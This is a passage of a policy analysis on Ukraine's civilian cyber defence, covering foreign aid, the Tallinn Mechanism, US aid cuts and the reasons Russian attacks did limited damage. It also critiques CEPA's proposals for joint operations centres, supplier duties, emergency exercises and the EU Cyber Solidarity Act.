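According to CCDCOE, Microsoft set up a 24-hour encrypted line to the Ukrainian government and provided technical support worth more than half a billion dollars. Google offered to protect more than 150 Ukrainian websites from denial-of-service attacks. The security company Mandiant searched the networks of Naftogaz, the state gas company, for hidden intruders free of charge. The World (2022) reported that the search was part of the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaboration, a group of dozens of American companies. Greg Rattray founded the group.

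Some of the help was wasted, so the value of a donation is a poor guide to how much it helped. Donors did not always know what Ukraine already had, so they sent tools that duplicated one another, did not work with existing systems or stayed unused. Ukraine also had too few skilled people to install everything. The companies also had commercial reasons to give. They learned about Russian attacks, which helped them protect other customers, and they could demonstrate their cloud services.

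This aid also left Ukraine dependent on its donors. More than 85% of the organisations in CCDCOE's survey rely heavily on American technology companies, and several experts said that organisations would have to rebuild their systems to change provider. The risk became clear in October 2022, when Elon Musk said that SpaceX would stop providing Starlink free of charge. He also refused to switch it on for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet. Most survey respondents still thought Russian attacks were a greater danger to their data than foreign control.

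### The Tallinn Mechanism

Governments friendly to Ukraine set up the Tallinn Mechanism in December 2023 to coordinate their help for its civilian cyber defence. They had committed €302.6 million by March 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint statement from Tallinn Mechanism member states* (2026). Spain became the fifteenth member that autumn.

The money pays to protect state registers and online services, energy companies and utilities. By November 2026, the partners had finished more than ten projects and had about 30 under way. Italy, for example, spent almost €900,000 on two projects in the Ternopil region, including a secure network, according to Babel's *Італія виділить ще €1 мільйон, щоб посилити український кіберзахист*. Italy also paid for the National Security and Defense Council's review of Ukraine's cyber defences.

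Funding may have slowed. The €302.6 million averages about €11 million a month, but the National Security and Defense Council reported in November that partners had allocated just over €32.4 million in 2026, or about €3 million a month. The two figures may not be comparable, because governments can promise money long before they assign it to projects.

Speed is also a problem. At the members' meeting in Rome that month, Serhii Prokopenko, a Council official, proposed a fund that could pay for urgent needs quickly. He argued that Ukraine needed it before winter because Russian attacks on critical infrastructure were increasing. The partners welcomed the idea, but the Council did not report that anyone had contributed money.

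### American cuts

The United States was the largest source of help for many Ukrainian organisations. Its development agency, USAID, committed more than $200 million to Ukrainian cybersecurity over about five years, and the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command also helped, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times. On 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump took office, the State Cyber Protection Centre announced that USAID had given it a data storage system and new tools for CERT-UA.

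His administration soon began to cut foreign aid. In April 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Ukraine Is an ‘Easy Target’ for Russian Hackers After US Aid Cut* reported that the cuts had reduced American cyber assistance. According to heise online's summary of the report, *Loss of US aid makes Ukraine an "easy target" for cyber attacks*, dozens of people lost their contracts or had to stop work. They had been helping hundreds of Ukrainian institutions, including power plants, the National Bank and nuclear facilities. Promised equipment and software did not arrive.

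An opinion article in The Cipher Brief said in March 2025 that the State Department had kept one USAID programme for the government and critical infrastructure, but had stopped funding the kind of civilian cyber support that the Tallinn Mechanism provides. The United States was still listed as a member of the Mechanism in November 2026, but this does not show that it was paying. ACAPS (2025), which analyses humanitarian crises, found too little public information to tell which USAID programmes in Ukraine had continued, resumed or ended.

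The cuts did not cause the disaster headlines suggested, and the most serious incidents became rarer in 2025. But the equipment already delivered kept working, private cloud services remained, and European governments were still funding projects. The effects of missing updates and departed experts may also take years to appear.

### Why Russia did not do more damage

Many analysts expected Russian hackers to cripple Ukraine's communications and power supply in 2022. This did not happen, and Axon and colleagues think the reasons are still unclear. Some researchers suggest that Russia held back its best tools, perhaps for a conflict with NATO, or that it preferred spying and propaganda to sabotage. Others think it had not prepared properly, or was never as capable as people believed.

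Ukrainian officials disagree about how far Russia has changed its aims. The National Security and Defense Council writes that in 2025 Russian groups moved from mass destructive attacks to settling into networks for the long term. Potii told the Estonian Information System Authority that the number of destructive attacks had not fallen, and that people noticed them less because defenders had stopped many at an early stage, but he gave no figures that would settle the disagreement. If the Council is right, Russia chose part of the recent calm and could end it, whereas Potii's account would mean that Ukraine's defenders deserve more of the credit.

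Kott and colleagues argue that Ukraine's main strength was recovering from attacks that succeeded. In March 2022 the telecoms company Ukrtelecom lost 87% of its network capacity and restored it within 15 hours. Starlink terminals began to arrive four days after the attack on Viasat's modems. Ukraine also has hundreds of internet and mobile providers, so no single attack could cut off the whole country. When a mobile network was damaged, other operators let its customers use their networks.

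This is the best-supported explanation for why the damage was short-lived, because it rests on specific attacks and recovery times. One of its authors, George Dubynskyi, worked for the digital ministry, but the outages and recoveries were public. "Bottom-up" also means something different here, since nobody created hundreds of small internet providers as a defence against Russia. Recovery does little against spying, though, because the Russians still know what they read in a mailbox after a company restores it from a copy.

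Foreign companies contributed to these recoveries. Telecoms providers kept backups in foreign clouds, and CCDCOE calls American platforms essential to Ukraine's survival. The people whom Axon and colleagues interviewed also valued the companies' speed, though none of them were Ukrainian, which may partly explain this view. They thought the help had worked because Ukraine already had skilled defenders, years of experience with Russian attacks and foreign companies that knew its networks. Without these, the donated software might have been much less effective.

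The National Security and Defense Council's explanation is very different from Ilves and Rogers's. It counts eight of the ten main bodies in Ukraine's cyber defence as military or law enforcement organisations, and believes this militarised structure gave Ukraine an advantage. The Council's own staff coordinate the system it was judging, and it does not compare Ukraine with a country that organises its defence differently. Still, the state did stop some dangerous attacks. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders found malware in time to prevent a power cut that could have affected about two million people.

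The volunteers' contribution is the hardest to show. CERT-UA counted 1,048 serious incidents in 2022, when volunteering peaked, and about a third as many the next year. The volunteers may have kept 2022 from being worse, but their work probably doesn't explain why serious incidents kept falling for years after many of them had left. Neither CSIS nor CCDCOE names an attack that volunteers stopped, although the organisations they helped may have had good reason not to disclose such attacks. The personal contacts have lasted better than the volunteering, and many of CCDCOE's respondents still relied on them in 2025.

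## CEPA's proposals for the United States and Europe

Ilves and Rogers want the United States to set up joint operations centres with private companies, make large companies help their suppliers, and practise for a national emergency. They want Europe to put an existing law on mutual help into effect and to test its defences more. They spend only a few sentences on each proposal, and none of the proposals involves volunteers.

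The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including finance, energy and water. Companies mostly share warnings within their own sector. Each sector has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance and an office of the Department of Energy for energy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supports them all.

Much of the US system is voluntary, although Ilves and Rogers call it top-down. CISA can give federal agencies binding orders, but it relies mainly on advice and cooperation when dealing with companies. Ukraine's SSSCIP can now give binding orders to the owners of critical infrastructure, so Ukraine's system is more top-down in this respect.

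### Watching networks together

American companies and the government now mainly exchange findings, such as the address of a malicious server. A bank, for example, has to recognise an attack, describe it and perhaps clear the text with its lawyers before anyone else hears of it. Ilves and Rogers propose joint centres where government analysts and companies' specialists would watch the same networks in real time. The centres would start with finance, where they think trust is highest.

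The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the legal basis for today's exchanges. It protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat information and monitoring networks for attacks, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. It also gives competitors an antitrust exemption, so two banks can share information about an attack without fear of an antitrust case.

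Congress has let this law lapse twice since September 2025, reviving it for months at a time, and it is due to lapse again on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A bank is unlikely to let officials watch its network under a law that may expire within weeks.

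The nearest existing project is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run it with companies that volunteer, and it seems to be focusing on finance first, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. It collects reports of software flaws, many of which were found with AI, then checks the reports and removes duplicates. It does not monitor networks and cannot order companies to fix flaws. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

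Privacy is the main objection to going further. Under the 2015 law, companies must remove personal details unrelated to a threat before they share information about it. Nobody can do that by hand while officials watch live traffic. Banks may also worry that an official will notice a fault and tell their regulator. The law limits how regulators may use what companies share, but it was written with reports in mind, and it is uncertain whether the limits would cover everything an official might see on a screen.

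Ilves and Rogers reply only that "governments cannot defend what they cannot see". A better reply is that companies could send alerts and login records to a joint centre and keep customers' data to themselves, so the analysts would not need to see everything. Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre already works partly from logs that institutions send it.

Supporters of the present system can cite the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone networks. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Brown (2026) credits cooperation under the 2015 law with containing the hackers in the United States and warning 80 other countries. Brown is a lawyer whose firm advises large companies, and the praise she cites comes from the FBI, which took part, but the case still suggests that sharing findings can work without a joint centre.

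One drawback of starting with finance is that large banks can afford good security teams, so they probably need the government's analysts less than most organisations do. In July 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, drew attention to attacks on water systems in several US states. A town water company would have more to gain from a joint centre than a large bank, but it might have nobody to send to one.

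### Making large companies help their suppliers

Ilves and Rogers propose requiring the largest companies in each sector to help smaller suppliers improve their defences. They do not say which companies would count as the largest, what help they would have to give or who would pay.

The reason for the proposal is sound. NotPetya reached its victims through a small company's accounting program, and the hackers who used Claude reached hotel guests through the companies that ran the hotels' Wi-Fi. But large suppliers can be weak too. In 2020 Russia's SVR spied on American agencies through SolarWinds, whose network management software many large organisations used. In 2024 criminals disrupted payments across American healthcare by attacking Change Healthcare, which belonged to one of the country's biggest companies.

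CISA's current plans are milder. Its October 2026 strategy, *CISA 2030*, promises to strengthen supply-chain integrity and offers guidance on software security, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026). A legal duty would also go against the administration's general approach, which Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes as favouring voluntary partnerships over new regulation. Europe's NIS2 directive is stricter. It requires the organisations it covers to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, though it does not oblige them to provide help.

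The large companies would object to the cost and liability. If a bank sent an engineer to secure the company that prints its statements and hackers broke in anyway, that company's other customers might sue the bank. To avoid this, the bank could stop using small suppliers, which would hurt the businesses the rule was meant to protect.

Congress could reduce these risks by limiting the duty to specific actions, such as passing on warnings and paying for login protection, and by shielding companies that take them in good faith. A specific duty would also be easier to enforce than a general one to "help". The proposal draws little on Ukraine's experience, since Ilves and Rogers's account of Ukraine's defences does not describe large companies protecting their suppliers.

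### Practising for an emergency

Ilves and Rogers say that US law lets the government "direct the response" to a major cyber crisis, but that it has never used these powers. They do not name the law, but they most likely mean the powers that Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security in November 2021, which are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code.

The Secretary can declare a "significant incident" if one has happened or is about to, and existing money and staff are probably not enough to deal with it. CISA's director then coordinates how federal agencies help the victims, and works with states and companies. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. It also lets CISA use a special fund to pay for things like malware analysis or replacement equipment.

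The claim that nobody has used these powers holds up at least until the end of September 2025. The budget that the White House (2026) published in April shows that the fund still held its full $80 million at that point. The Secretary could have made a declaration without spending any money, but this is unlikely because a declaration is allowed only when other resources fall short. The budget also includes $20 million of spending for the following year, but only as an estimate.

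However, "direct" overstates the Secretary's powers under this law. According to the U.S. Code, Congress intended them to enable "voluntary assistance" to organisations outside the federal government. The Secretary could offer the water company experts and new computers, but could not use this law to make it switch off its pumps.

The government does have such authority over electricity. If the President declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures, according to the Federal Register (2018). A separate, broader power lets the Energy Secretary require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The Energy Secretary had signed five such orders in 2025 by late July, and the fifth kept generating units available to meet high demand,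 according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Issues Emergency Order to Safeguard Mid-Atlantic Power Grid*. Officials therefore have some practice in giving orders to power companies, though not during a cyberattack.

Exercises with industry are not new either. The organisation that sets reliability rules for the North American grid simulates an attack every two years, and more than 6,000 people from over 400 organisations took part in 2017, according to Utility Dive. *CISA 2030* also promises modernised exercises. Ilves and Rogers's proposal would add most if senior officials and company heads took part and practised making decisions together. During a real attack, the FBI might want a company to leave its infected servers untouched as evidence, while the company wants to wipe them and reopen. An exercise would show whether anyone has the authority to settle the dispute.

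*Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, provides some evidence that the problem is real. It concludes that overlapping jurisdictions and gaps in policy damaged the responses to the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare.

Companies may be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses to regulators and competitors, but many join the grid exercises, which suggests that organisers can overcome this. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary's powers expire in November 2028. An exercise before then would help Congress decide whether to renew them and whether a voluntary approach is enough.

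### What CISA can take on

All three proposals would give CISA more work. Staffing one operations-centre seat around the clock takes about five people, and CISA has been shrinking. By November 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, a loss of almost a third, and the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting another 867 positions and $385 million. The cuts would fall partly on staff who deal with companies and protect critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

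Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told senators on 19 November that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security". He would not say whether he would ask for a larger budget until he had seen what the agency lacked.

Six days later the White House changed course on staffing, announcing that CISA had added more than 200 people, would hire more than 400 others in the coming months and no longer had to observe hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. These hires would not replace everyone who left. New staff may also wait a long time to start. In September, about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

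Exercises are the most realistic of the three proposals for CISA in its current state, because they are occasional and the agency already runs some. Even so, CISA warned Congress in February that a government shutdown would delay exercises and security assessments, as well as a long-awaited rule requiring infrastructure companies to report serious incidents (Gottumukkala (2026)). Like a joint operations centre, that rule would let the government see more of what is happening, but it would need far fewer people.

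### Europe's Cyber Solidarity Act

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act (Regulation 2025/38) came into force on 4 February 2025. It sets up a network of operations centres, called cyber hubs, to detect threats and pass warnings across borders. It also creates an emergency mechanism that pays for testing and mutual help, and a reserve of private companies that can assist during a large attack.

The network, which grew out of a pilot project that began in 2021, is still incomplete. Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, reports that in April 2023 the European Commission chose three groups of countries to build cross-border centres, which it hoped could be working by early 2024. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Cyber Solidarity Act* counts only two cross-border hubs from the pilot. In 2026 the ECCC, the EU body that funds the hubs, was still inviting countries to apply.

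The reserve is further along. ENISA agreed in August 2025 to run it with €36 million over three years, according to the blog Zero Day Diary's *ENISA taking over the EU Cybersecurity Reserve makes cyber solidarity more operational* (2026). By June 2026, the EU had admitted Ukraine to the reserve, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). No country seems to have announced using the reserve, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly its specialists would arrive.

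It is also small, at about €12 million a year for 27 member states and several partners. The Tallinn Mechanism's members committed more than eight times the three-year total to Ukraine alone in a little over two years, although that money also buys equipment. If Russia attacked several EU countries at once, they would compete for the same private specialists.

Ilves and Rogers are therefore right that the EU still has to make the Act work. The main obstacle to the network of hubs is probably that governments treat weaknesses in their own networks as a national security matter and are reluctant to reveal them to 26 other governments. A hub can reduce this problem by sharing the traces of an attack without naming the victim, as CERT-UA often does.

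### Standards and stress tests

Ilves and Rogers write that EU technical standards take around six years to agree. They give no source and do not say which standards they counted or when they started counting, so readers cannot confirm the figure. A comparable cybersecurity project, the EU's first common certification scheme for security products, was somewhat faster. It took about four and a half years from the Commission's request in July 2019 to its adoption in January 2024, though it built on older standards and was not itself a new standard.

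CEPA's complaint that standards often arrive after the laws they support is easier to defend. The Commission asked for standards under the EU's AI Act in 2023, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing some of the Act's rules partly because the standards were not ready. But setting standards faster would do little for the Cyber Solidarity Act, which depends more on money, staff and trust between governments.

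Ilves and Rogers also want cybersecurity agencies to run stress tests in addition to checking compliance. An inspector might find that a water company has a written backup policy, but asking the company to restore its billing system from the backup might reveal that the backup drive is plugged into the same server, where attackers could erase it too.

Article 12 of the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, *Regulation (EU) 2025/38* (2025), already provides for "coordinated preparedness testing", and the original proposal was aimed at hospitals, transport and energy companies. If nobody calls on the EU's cybersecurity reserve, its companies can use the time they were paid for to prepare for attacks. A separate law requires the most important financial companies to undergo tests that imitate real hackers. Ilves and Rogers are mostly asking agencies to use these powers more often.

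Testing will achieve little unless someone also pays for repairs. Ukraine has a backlog of unfixed flaws, and a European town hall with one overworked technician might also struggle to fix what the tests find.

Ilves and Rogers have reason to oppose "additional reporting layers". A European bank that loses customers' data may have to report the same attack to a financial regulator and a data protection authority, on different forms. Europe could reduce this paperwork without asking for less information, and the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports in November 2025. But Ukraine's experience does not support less reporting. Law 4336 requires owners of state systems to report every incident, and CERT-UA could warn the public about LAMEHUG only because recipients had reported the emails.

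### What other countries can copy

Countries at peace could adopt Ukraine's most useful practices. Any national response team could publish quick, detailed warnings, as CERT-UA did with LAMEHUG. Monitoring many institutions together and tracing attacks to their original cause require money and skilled staff, and most Western governments have more of both than Ukraine does.

Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre mainly monitors government bodies, so it is a weak precedent for joint monitoring of banks. If the US government wanted to copy the centre, it would do better to start with state and local governments.

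Ilves and Rogers also leave out the best-supported lesson from Ukraine, which is to prepare for a quick recovery like Ukrtelecom's or Kyivstar's. CISA already recommends something similar through its CI Fortify programme, launched in May 2026, which advises infrastructure operators to plan how to disconnect their industrial equipment from business systems and outside suppliers, keep essential services going, and restore damaged systems while still cut off (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). At the water company, the pumps would keep running while someone cleaned the accountant's computer. Moving copies of state data abroad also works in peacetime, as Estonia showed when it arranged to keep copies of its main registers in Luxembourg years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

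Other parts of Ukraine's defence are much harder to copy. Few Western voters would let military and law enforcement bodies dominate the protection of hospitals and banks in peacetime, and a country that had not been invaded would be unlikely to attract as many volunteers.

Ukraine's foreign helpers were also not at war. If NATO were at war, dozens of governments would ask Microsoft and Google for help at once, and the companies might have to defend their own systems first.

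Constant attacks have given Ukrainian defenders experience that no course can provide. The United States is attacked even more often, according to Microsoft's ranking, but the attacks are spread across thousands of companies that rarely discuss them. Exercises can replace some of the missing experience, but they are least effective at reproducing surprise because participants usually know the date.

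### Which proposals answer AI

Almost everything Ilves and Rogers recommend would still make sense even if Russian hackers had never used AI. Weak suppliers, unclear authority and untested backups were already problems in 2017. Their article's warnings about AI therefore do little to support the proposals. This doesn't count against the proposals themselves, since most of the attacks on Ukraine also work without AI.

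Joint operations centres are arguably the proposal best suited to countering AI-assisted attacks, because they could shorten the time between the first sign of an attack and the response. Business groups also cite speed in arguing for renewal of the information-sharing law, saying that AI can find and exploit flaws at machine speed. But if analysts need a lawyer's permission to disconnect a server, the response will still be slow, however early they see the attack. Ilves and Rogers do not say whether the centres' analysts would have the authority to respond to attacks or only to monitor them.

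Gold Eagle responds to AI more directly. CISA says AI is finding so many software flaws that the agency's existing reporting system needs support to handle them, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The June executive order behind Gold Eagle also sets up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Ilves and Rogers don't mention Gold Eagle or the testing.

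CEPA also proposes nothing for the companies that make AI models, although Anthropic's records provided the fullest evidence of Russian hackers using an AI agent. A bank sees only the attack on its own network, while the company running the model may see the same hackers preparing attacks on twenty organisations and could warn the targets before the first email arrives. If Washington builds a joint centre for finance, it would have good reason to include AI companies alongside the banks.
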